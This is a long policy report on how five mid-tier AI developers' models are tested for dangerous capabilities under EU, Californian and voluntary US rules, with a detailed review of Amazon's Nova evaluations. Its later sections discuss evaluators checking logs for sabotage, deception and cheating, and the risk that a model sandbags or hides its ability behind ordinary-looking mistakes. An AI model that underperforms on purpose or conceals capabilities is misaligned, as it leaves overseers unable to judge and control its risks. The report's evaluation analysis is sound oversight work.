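Testers may also prefer famous models because they attract readers and donors, though no tester gives this as a reason and the evidence is thin. METR depends on donations, and in late 2025 it told potential donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A result on a new Claude model would probably help METR raise that money more than a result on IBM's Granite. METR's first report on DeepSeek appeared in February 2025, a few weeks after the company's R1 model made headlines around the world. But METR also measured Qwen2-72B, a year-old model that few people outside the field had heard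 of. Fame could influence a choice between two otherwise equally useful tests, but there is no sign that it has a larger effect.

### Why some trailing models get tested

The simplest explanation is that the mid-tier firms' models are behind the leaders, and testers want to know how capable the best models are. Consistent with this, METR chose not to re-measure some older models because they had been far from the frontier. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the series, asserts that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier.

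METR's own results contradict that claim. In its June 2025 data, Qwen2-72B has a time horizon of just over two minutes and Qwen2.5-72B about five. The four DeepSeek models range from 18 to 31 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, then the leading model in the series, is at 92. METR must have known that a Qwen model from the previous year wouldn't set a record.

METR had to test the weaker models to answer a different question, which was how far Chinese developers were behind. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the leading models of late 2024.

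Other exceptions also trailed the leading models overall, but their results were relevant to something the tester or a developer already wanted to know. METR, which tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, was also advising OpenAI on its assessment of that model's risks. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out. AISI tested GLM-5.2 because it might lead the open-weight models.

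The mid-tier Western models seem to lack such a role. They seldom set records, they aren't Chinese, and AISI chose none of them as candidates to lead the open-weight group. This inference rests on a small number of testers' choices. The DeepSeek and Qwen study shows that METR was willing to test trailing models in 2025, but it may have less capacity to test them now. After adding Kimi K2 Thinking to its log in November 2025, METR added only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to May 2026.

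Being near the top doesn't guarantee coverage either. METR's log contains few Google models and none from Meta, even though Meta took part in METR's pilot assessment of company risk. Coverage depends on rank, but also on how much spare time the tester has and what question it is studying.

The EU's AI Office has reason to ask how dangerous European models such as Mistral's are, because European law places duties on developers. The office already pays METR for technical assistance, but that contract supports methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and METR doesn't describe it as a contract to test particular models.

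Testers could also compare a model with a fixed capability threshold, regardless of how it ranks against other models. AISI's early criteria left room for this because they began with the risk that a model has harmful capabilities, but AISI also relied on training compute and the previous best score, so it still tended to focus on the leaders. How much this matters depends on how far the mid-tier firms lag behind.

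If Mistral or IBM released a model that looked likely to take the open-weight lead in cyber capability, AISI would have the same reason to test it as it had to test GLM-5.2. If AISI still didn't test it, trailing position would be a much less convincing explanation for leaving these developers out.

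## What must these developers test and publish themselves?

METR and SecureBio choose whom to test, but a law can make a developer test its own models and bring in outsiders. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding of the three relevant sets of rules, and the only one that normally requires outside evaluators to test a model for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The White House accord consists of voluntary promises by six American companies, none of them among the five mid-tier firms.

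All five firms have signed the EU code, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act calls models "with systemic risk". A firm without such a model can therefore sign the whole code and have no obligations under that chapter.

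The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. A firm behind the leaders has grounds for that argument, because the Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Each year more firms can afford 10²⁵ operations while the most advanced models keep improving, so a model may well exceed the threshold and still be far less capable than they are. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't show which firms have a model above the threshold.

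### What a firm above the European threshold must test

A developer covered by the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three cover everything this report calls a dangerous capability, because loss of control includes a model creating or improving AI systems by itself.

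For each of these risks, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin for error. Each developer writes its own tiers, so two firms could judge equally capable models differently.

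The rules on elicitation are stricter than I would expect from a voluntary code, though the code often relies on the vague word "appropriate".

Testers must try to get at least as much capability out of the model as a relevant attacker could. If a criminal group could retrain an open-weight Granite model to remove its refusals and connect it to hacking tools, IBM's testers would have to account for that. The testing team should also have the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for repeat runs, and enough time. The code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests, while SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5.

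The code lets each firm choose its own tests, such as question sets, practical tasks, uplift studies or simulations, as long as they are at least state of the art. Even if all five firms complied fully, they wouldn't produce a common series of tests.

The code exempts developers from its rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already available to download, but it does not exempt them from testing. For example, the developer of a closed model that was weaker than Kimi K3 but above the threshold would not have to follow the theft rules, but would still have to assess whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

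### When a firm needs outside evaluators

In addition to the developer's own tests, the code normally requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model for each of these risks. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions.

The code allows two exceptions. One is for a developer that looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. It may then go ahead without them, but must count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This could easily happen to a mid-tier firm, because few groups do this work and METR is already busy.

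The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose Cohere wants to release a new Command model above the threshold and compares it with one of its older models. The older model can serve as the reference if Cohere put it on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025 and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A reference model released later must first have gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office.

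Cohere would then have to show three things about the new model. First, Cohere foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Third, Cohere knows of no other change, such as a new design or weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. Cohere would make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

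To qualify for the exemption, a developer must know the reference model well enough to carry out a full risk assessment of it, so being behind OpenAI isn't enough. Cohere, for example, presumably doesn't know GPT-6 that well. Downloading a Chinese model's parameters may not be enough either, since a full assessment also needs information about how the developer built the model. Most firms would probably use their own earlier models as the reference. A firm that is catching up quickly will lose the exemption even if it still trails the leaders, while one whose models stop improving can keep it.

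That is a sensible way to direct scarce testing effort, but a model from before July 2025 can become a reference without ever having had a dangerous capability test. If its developer never looked for a hazardous ability, a new model with the same ability could qualify for the exemption. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the new model's developer gets six months to find another reference or do the full assessment.

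### What the public gets to see

Most of the evidence goes to the AI Office. Before release, the developer must send it a report with all relevant test results, an explanation of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail, but Amazon, Microsoft and IBM are too large to qualify.

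The public is entitled to much less. The developer must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive material. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, its reference model. Mistral could therefore comply with the code without publishing any test scores.

The public may learn more from the access outside evaluators get after release. Unless the model is exempt as similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. SecureBio could use such access to run the Virology Capabilities Test on a closed model without refusals interfering. For open-weight models, offering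 the parameters for download can count as access.

How well this works depends on how words such as "adequate" are interpreted. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The 20-day example and the provision for versions with fewer safeguards give evaluators something specific to ask for, but a developer could still argue that a particular tester needs less.

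The AI Office's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office may therefore already know more about some of these firms' models than METR or SecureBio does.

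### Estimating which models cross the threshold

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. That gives

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

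The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Mistral Large 4, announced by Mistral on 6 October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Each training token therefore takes about 294 billion operations. The model would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 340 trillion. If its training total falls between those thresholds, the European rule applies but California's doesn't.

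These figures are estimates, and Mistral's announcement gives no token count. Other developers' token counts suggest a plausible range. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Mistral Large 4 would be at less than half the European threshold if it was trained on as many tokens as V3, and just above the threshold if it was trained on as many as Qwen3.

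Judging roughly from its training hardware, Mistral Large 4 is probably above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for these chips, the cluster would need about a month to reach the European threshold and about ten months to reach the Californian one. A month is not long to train a company's largest model, but ten months would be unusually long.

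The same arithmetic separates the other firms' models, at least the ones with published figures:

- Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a tenth of the European threshold.
- IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Small, from October 2025, has 9 billion active parameters. With about 22 trillion tokens, it comes to roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the threshold.
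- Cohere's Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and uses them all for every token. It would reach 10²⁵ after only 15 trillion tokens, so it could be on either side.
- Microsoft used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips for MAI-1-preview, from August 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would reach 10²⁵ in under three weeks.

Phi-4 and Granite 4.0 look safely below the European threshold, while Command A and MAI-1-preview may not be. All four are at least a year old, and a larger successor could easily be above it. Amazon doesn't publish Nova's parameter count, so the same calculation isn't possible for Nova.

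### California's two conditions

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers must count fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

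Amazon, Microsoft and IBM far exceed the revenue threshold, so only training compute matters for them. Mistral and Cohere are much smaller, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that "affiliates" may include major investors, which could lift a young company over the threshold. The company would still need to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the estimate above, Mistral Large 4 falls well short of that, and Command A would have needed about 150 trillion tokens to reach it.

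According to ZwillGen's (2025) summary of the law, a large developer must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to involve any.

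California therefore requires developers to publish more, while Europe does more to bring in outside testers. The European code requires outside tests for a model between the two thresholds, unless an exception applies, but the developer can share most of the results with only the AI Office. Mistral Large 4 is probably in this position.

### The White House accord

The accord does not cover Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

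Microsoft and Amazon had the chance to join the accord, which sets no penalties. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where other companies agreed to it, but neither company signed.

Signing would not necessarily have produced any dangerous capability scores. The controls are mainly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a risk closer to loss of control than to biological weapons. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments don't require the companies to release the auditors' findings either. If the audits lead to published tests, they will add to what is known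 about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which testers already cover best.

The table brings the three sets of rules together. The entries on training compute are estimates for the models named above.

| Firm | Signed the EU code | Above 10²⁵, so that the EU safety chapter applies | Covered by SB 53's main duties | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Probably, for Mistral Large 4 | Unlikely for Mistral Large 4 | No |
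| Cohere | Yes | Possibly, for Command A | Unlikely for Command A | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Unclear | Revenue is high enough; compute unclear | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not for Phi-4; possibly for MAI-1-preview | Revenue is high enough; compute unclear for MAI | No |
| IBM | Yes | Not for Granite 4.0 H-Small | Not for Granite 4.0 H-Small | No |

### Who has a safety framework?

Several developers promised to test for dangerous capabilities before any of these laws applied. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five mid-tier firms, agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, including Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft but not Mistral or IBM.

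METR's list is now a year old, and the rules have changed since. A large developer above California's threshold must publish a framework. A developer above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations must also have a framework, but it sends the full text to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. It need not publish even that if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer". If Mistral Large 4 is above the European threshold, Mistral should by now have given the AI Office a framework, unless it has persuaded the Commission that the model is an exception. IBM would have no such duty for a model the size of Granite 4.0 H-Small. Either firm may also have published a policy since METR compiled its list.

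METR checks each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, full elicitation and a schedule for testing. Microsoft's policy has all nine. Amazon's has eight, lacking only conditions for halting model development. Cohere's has four. These counts measure what the firms have promised, and a firm could score nine without publishing any test results.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. Outside testers concentrate on the same three areas. Microsoft uses a "deeper capability assessment" to decide whether a model has one of these abilities, and grades the risk as low, medium, high or critical.

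For weapons, the risk grade depends on the user's expertise and the kind of weapon. The risk is medium if the model gives some help to a specialist with a doctorate who is developing a known weapon. It is high if the model gives meaningful help to someone with only a science degree, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. Helping a specialist develop a new kind of weapon is also high risk, or critical if the threat is highly dangerous.

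This scale is easier to connect to real harm than a benchmark score, but harder for outsiders to check. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to keep flexibility while the science is still developing, so nobody can convert a score of, say, 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test into a grade.

The lowest grade also mixes capability with safeguards. A model counts as low risk if it gives only publicly available information or if it doesn't respond to dangerous questions. A capable model that always refused could therefore get the lowest grade. A low grade based on refusals would offer little reassurance about an open-weight model such as Phi-4, because users can train the refusals away. Microsoft's commitment to full elicitation should prevent this if its testers remove the refusals first.

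Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 gives results for harmful content and attempts to get around safeguards, but not for whether the model could help someone build weapons or attack networks. It also describes work by the Microsoft AI Red Team, which is separate from the model's developers. The team can find real faults, but it would not count as independent under the EU code because it is part of Microsoft. For MAI-1-preview, Microsoft used LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The voters are outsiders, but their preferences don't measure dangerous capabilities.

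Microsoft has a detailed framework but has not published grades for these two models in the areas it covers. Phi-4 may have been too weak to need the deeper assessment, but a sentence from Microsoft giving the grade and the reason would have been useful. Microsoft's agreements with the American and British institutes could fill the gap for later models, if those agreements cover MAI and someone publishes the results.

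### Cohere

Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework starts from the needs of business customers. The threats it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Malware overlaps with cyberattacks, but METR lists neither biological weapons nor autonomous AI research among the framework's threats.

The policy also lacks the elements most likely to produce a dangerous capability result, so Cohere could follow it fully without finding out whether Command can help someone make a virus. METR found measures to protect the model's parameters, safeguards for the model's use, accountability and a process for updating the policy. It did not find capability thresholds, conditions for halting development or release, a commitment to full elicitation, or a schedule for testing.

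Cohere's technical report on Command A reflects the same priorities. The safety tests cover violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, sexual content and child abuse. Companies that give customers or staff a chatbot need to know about these risks, and most will never have an employee who wants to build a weapon. But tests chosen to meet a bank's needs are a poor guide to what a malicious user could do with the model, especially since Cohere has let researchers download its parameters.

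Cohere would have to go further if it released a model in Europe that counted as having systemic risk. The code's four compulsory risks include biological weapons and loss of control, regardless of what a developer's customers care about. Cohere would need to set measurable risk tiers for them and, unless an exception applied, use outside evaluators. It already committed to this by signing the code, and whether the commitment takes effect depends only on the size of its next model.

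### IBM

IBM has no policy on METR's list, and by the estimate above, no Granite 4.0 model is large enough to fall under the European safety chapter. IBM did invite other kinds of outside scrutiny. When it released Granite 4.0, it announced that Granite had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and that it was paying outside researchers through the security company HackerOne to find ways to make the model misbehave.

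Neither the ISO 42001 certificate nor the HackerOne testing measures a dangerous capability. An ISO 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI work, so a firm could earn the certificate however capable its model is. The HackerOne researchers tested safeguards.

IBM's case for doing less is better than Cohere's or Microsoft's, because its models are smaller. H-Small activates 9 billion parameters for each token, compared with 49 billion in Mistral Large 4 and 111 billion in Command A. But small models have become steadily more capable, and neither law measures capability directly. Improved training data could make a future Granite model much better at finding software flaws while its training stayed under 10²⁵ operations. IBM would then have no duty under the safety chapter to test for that ability unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. To cross the compute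 threshold, IBM would need a training run about eight times as large as H-Small's.

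## What did outside reviewers find in Amazon's Nova models?

Amazon seems to have published more about dangerous capabilities in its own models than Microsoft, Cohere or IBM. In July 2025 and January 2026, its staff released evaluations of two Nova models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Both times they brought in METR to look at AI research, and a specialist firm, Nemesys Insights, to look at weapons. Neither reviewer thought either model had crossed Amazon's thresholds, but Nemesys found something worrying in each.

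### Amazon's three thresholds

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets a "Critical Capability Threshold" in each of three areas. A model crosses the threshold if it can do the following:

- Weapons: teach someone without expertise, interactively and at an expert's level, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon reliably.
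- Cyberattack: enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- AI research: replace human researchers and fully automate the making of new models that pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on weapons.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the model's help must also go materially beyond what people can get from published research, web searches or existing tools.

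Amazon's thresholds are high, so finding that a model is below them rules out only the worst cases. A model that did nine-tenths of an AI researcher's work would stay below the AI research threshold. The weapons threshold concerns help to non-experts, so a model that helped a biologist with a doctorate make a known weapon would stay below it, although Microsoft would grade that as at least a medium risk.

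Amazon promises to test each frontier model in two stages before release. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections are good enough. Refusals and filters should count only in the second stage. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon won't release it without adequate safeguards.

Amazon also promises to publish information about the evaluation in connection with each launch. It thanks METR for feedback on the framework, so METR had a chance to criticise the threshold before judging Nova against it.

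### Weapons

Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model in mid-2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Amazon employees, compares it with the older Nova Pro on four sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Premier scored only slightly higher than Pro on knowledge of hazardous facts, but it was much better at fixing laboratory procedures. In ProtocolQA, each of the 108 questions contains a protocol with one serious error, and the model has to pick the right correction. Premier got 48% right and Pro 34%. On a harder test with open-ended questions, Premier scored 23% and Pro 10%.

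Nemesys then selected 120 prompts, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Three specialists scored every response for accuracy, completeness and safety. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk, where lower is safer.

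Krishna and colleagues describe the 44 answers as a 61% "false-negative rate" but don't give the denominator. The figure would fit if experts had marked 72 of the 120 prompts as off-limits, in which case Premier would have refused or deflected the other 28. The denominator can't be the 78 direct answers, because 44 is 56% of 78.

Nemesys called its analysis limited and exploratory. It concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the weapons threshold in biology. Krishna and colleagues don't define this ability, but it is presumably answering hazardous questions with accurate technical information. Premier's refusals often failed to keep users from drawing on this ability. An attacker would still need the details Premier left out, as well as materials and laboratory skill.

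The Nemesys analysis had several gaps. Krishna and colleagues describe the weapons tests as including "uplift" studies, but Nemesys couldn't measure uplift because nobody compared performance on a task with and without Premier. Nemesys asked only about biology, not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 42 refusals and deflections are weak evidence of what information Premier could have provided. Nemesys chose the prompts, but it is unclear who sent them to the model. Krishna and colleagues write that Amazon shares prompts and outputs with its assessors, so this may have been an outside review and not an independent test.

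The next evaluation included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 29% for Nova 2.0 Lite, 30% for Premier and 15% for Nova 1.0 Pro, compared with the virologists' average of 22.1%. Amazon ran the test itself and reported the best result from Lite's three reasoning settings, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with SecureBio's.

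If Amazon used all 322 questions, the one-point difference between Lite and Premier is about three questions, which is negligible. Lite could thus troubleshoot virology experiments about as well as Premier, Amazon's previous flagship. Lite is meant for everyday work and, according to Amazon, costs about a seventh as much as Premier.

Nemesys ran a much larger study of Lite, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys concluded that Lite was below the overall weapons threshold but gave people meaningful uplift in the radiological domain by improving the scientific and technical parts of their attack planning. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of related topics. Krishna and colleagues don't report that anyone repeated the study to check whether these measures worked.

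This is probably the most important outside finding about Nova, but Krishna and colleagues cover it in one paragraph. They don't report the size of the uplift, who took part, how many people worked on each kind of weapon, or what the comparison group used. UK AISI, by contrast, published the size of the effect in its uplift study.

Readers would need the same details to judge the reassuring results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Suppose Nemesys divided 800 people evenly among the four kinds of weapon and gave half of each group access to Lite. With 100 people in each half and a success rate of around 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 14 percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss a rise from 50% to 60%. If every participant worked on all four kinds, the margin would be about 7 points. Nemesys may have used a better design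 than these, but Amazon hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell.

The overall verdict could still be right, because Amazon's threshold is met only if a non-expert can reliably make and use a weapon, and someone with a better plan would still need radioactive material. But the threshold applies to each of the four kinds of weapon, so weak results for the other three can't offset a strong radiological one.

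Krishna and colleagues also treat the chemical, biological and nuclear results as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work. If they are right, participants probably used Lite with its safeguards on. The study would then measure the product customers get rather than the underlying model's full capabilities.

### AI research

METR worked from records of tests that Amazon had already run. The main test was RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that METR designed. The model works alone on a computer, editing and running code, and receives a score for what it submits.

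In one task, the tested model has to repair a language model whose embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, are corrupted. Premier used a series of error messages to work out the size of the damaged model and rebuilt it, but its submission crashed when the grading software tried to load it. Lite found the right component in a smaller working model and copied it across, which failed because the sizes didn't match.

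Another task is to make a model that fills in missing words, using only a short list of permitted operations. Premier's entry reached a loss of about 7.84. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, the typical probability *p* that the entry gave to the correct word follows from the loss:

$$p = e^{-\text{loss}} = e^{-7.84} \approx \frac{1}{2500}$$

Krishna and colleagues call this stable performance, in line with the model Premier started from, but an entry that gives the right word a 1-in-2,500 chance is nearly useless. Lite tried several designs for the same task without accounting for the need to train them.

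METR read the full transcripts for six of Premier's tasks and rescored the model's submissions by hand, after removing problems caused by the test software. Every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR saw no evidence that refusals made Premier look less capable than it was.

Amazon had also put copies of Premier into simulated research projects, with another model inventing scenarios to provoke unsafe behaviour. In 100 rounds, judge models flagged something in 56% of scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided none of it crossed a threshold. METR searched the logs for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or cheating for a higher score, and found none. However, filters had been active during the runs, and METR recommended repeating some runs with safeguards off to check that Premier had not been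 "sandbagging", or performing below its real ability.

METR judged that Premier had not crossed the AI research threshold. It thought better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change that, and advised Amazon to retest as the model changed. These conclusions are available only in Amazon's paraphrase.

Krishna and colleagues printed METR's own statement on Lite, in which METR again believed that the model was below the AI research threshold, "based primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us". These results were RE-Bench transcripts and scores on standard benchmarks. Krishna and colleagues report no simulations for Lite and don't mention repeating any of Premier's simulations with safeguards off.

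Amazon also gave METR information that helped rule out severely inadequate elicitation, and an upper limit on how long it uses a model internally before releasing it. The limit matters because a company can speed up its own research with an unreleased model. If that delay were a year, an assessment of Lite would reveal little about the models Amazon's researchers were using at the time. METR wrote that the information made it more confident that Amazon's results didn't severely underestimate the current risk.

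### What can reviewers learn from transcripts?

A reviewer who sees only a score of zero can't tell whether the model misunderstood the task, refused it, or solved it and then ran into a bug in the test software. Reading the transcript usually shows which of these happened, and takes less work than running a new test. The developer can also add background information, as Amazon did for Lite.

Six failed tasks may seem like thin evidence. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of similar tasks, the chance that it fails all six is

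$$P(\text{six failures}) = (1-p)^6$$

The chance of six failures in a row falls to 5% when *p*, the chance of success on each task, is about 0.39. Six failures therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds on a third of such tasks, even if the six were a fair sample. But a model that could replace a company's research staff would have to succeed far more often than that. METR's evidence is good enough to judge Premier against Amazon's very high threshold, but much weaker on whether Premier could noticeably speed up a human researcher.

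The main limitation is that reviewers can't try anything the developer didn't try. METR could choose the scaffold when it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models, but with Nova it could only judge from the records whether Amazon's set-up was reasonable. Amazon also chose which logs to send and described them as representative. If Amazon had left out a successful run, METR would have had no direct way to notice. A model that deliberately hid its ability could also produce a transcript full of ordinary-looking mistakes.

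These problems will become more serious as models improve. Premier did so badly that a better set-up was unlikely to change the verdict. If a future Amazon model completed four of the six tasks, the verdict could depend on how much effort Amazon had put into elicitation, and METR would probably need to run the model itself.

### Cyberattacks

Amazon didn't name any outside body that had examined either model's hacking ability. Its own staff gave Premier 40 capture-the-flag challenges and found no consistent improvement over Nova Pro. Premier did solve a simple challenge in which the flag was inside a compressed program. It recognised the type of compression, unpacked the program and ran it.

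In a harder challenge, Premier correctly planned an attack on software that loads saved Python objects, but Amazon's content filters blocked the model before it could write working code. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge, explains several of the other failures.

That explanation weakens their conclusion. If filters and trained caution made Premier fail, its real hacking ability, which Amazon's maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure, could be higher than its score. The explanation may also give the safeguards too much credit. In one cryptography puzzle, Premier described the right approach but never did the arithmetic, which lack of skill would explain just as well.

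Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware that evades detection and find unknown flaws in open-source projects. They concluded that it had "capable guardrails". This is useful to know about a hosted product, but it doesn't show what Premier could do without those guardrails.

The tests of Lite were more realistic. Krishna and colleagues report that Lite made a 7.5% gain over Nova 1.0 Pro on the same kind of challenges in guided mode, where the tester breaks each challenge into smaller questions. If they mean percentage points, Lite solved three more challenges out of 40. Most of the improvement came on the easy ones. Amazon then connected Lite to practice networks from Hack The Box, a hacking training service. Lite first worked alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally with a person helping. Amazon saw a marginal improvement in cloud security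 testing and judged that Lite had not crossed the threshold.

Including a human helper was a good choice because Amazon's cyber threshold concerns what a model enables a person to do. However, Krishna and colleagues describe that person as a "non-expert" in one place and as moderately skilled in another. The framework uses a moderately skilled attacker, who needs less help than a non-expert, so a model would reach that threshold sooner.

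Amazon lists several outside companies, including Gray Swan, that tested how robust Nova 2's safety guardrails were. Their work doesn't replace an outside test of the model's hacking ability, and readers must rely on Amazon's own account of the result on hacking.

### Did the reviewers call Nova safe?

In both papers, Amazon's staff write that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release with its current protections. The table shows how much of the evidence Amazon says outsiders examined. It includes Nova 2 Pro, a stronger model than Lite.

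| Area | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Nova 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nemesys: 120 biology prompts | Nemesys: study with nearly 800 participants | Nemesys: verdict only |
| Cyberattack | No named outside body | No named outside body | No named outside body |
| AI research | METR: transcripts of six tasks, simulation logs | METR: transcripts, benchmark scores | METR: verdict only |

METR's statement on Lite doesn't support such a broad summary. METR gave an opinion on one threshold, didn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, and didn't say whether Amazon should release the model. Nemesys's reported conclusions cover only weapons. Either body may have told Amazon more in private, but the published evidence shows only that each thought the models were below the threshold it examined.

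Amazon also overstated the reviews elsewhere. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the work of Nemesys and METR on Premier as "independent verification", but METR verified Amazon's interpretation of runs that Amazon itself had carried out.

Krishna and colleagues also conclude that Lite "does not enable material uplift for weaponization", although Nemesys had found meaningful uplift in planning a radiological attack. They may mean that the new filters solved the problem, or that planning an attack doesn't count as weaponization, but they don't explain which.

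Amazon still deserves credit for commissioning the weapons studies and publishing unwelcome results. Without them, nobody outside the company would have known that an inexpensive model from a firm behind the leading developers could improve a plan for a radiological attack. A model from Cohere or IBM could have a similar ability that nobody has looked for.

### Nova 2 Pro and Ergo

The published evaluation of Lite didn't cover Amazon's strongest model at the time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced Lite on 2 December 2025 together with a preview of Nova 2 Pro, which it called its "most intelligent model" (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025).

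Judging by Amazon's own scores, Lite's results may be a fair guide to Pro's scientific knowledge but may understate its ability to hack or do AI engineering. Amazon reports that Pro scored 81.4% and Lite 79.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, which tests practical work at a computer's command line, with Pro scoring 41.3% and Lite 32.5%.

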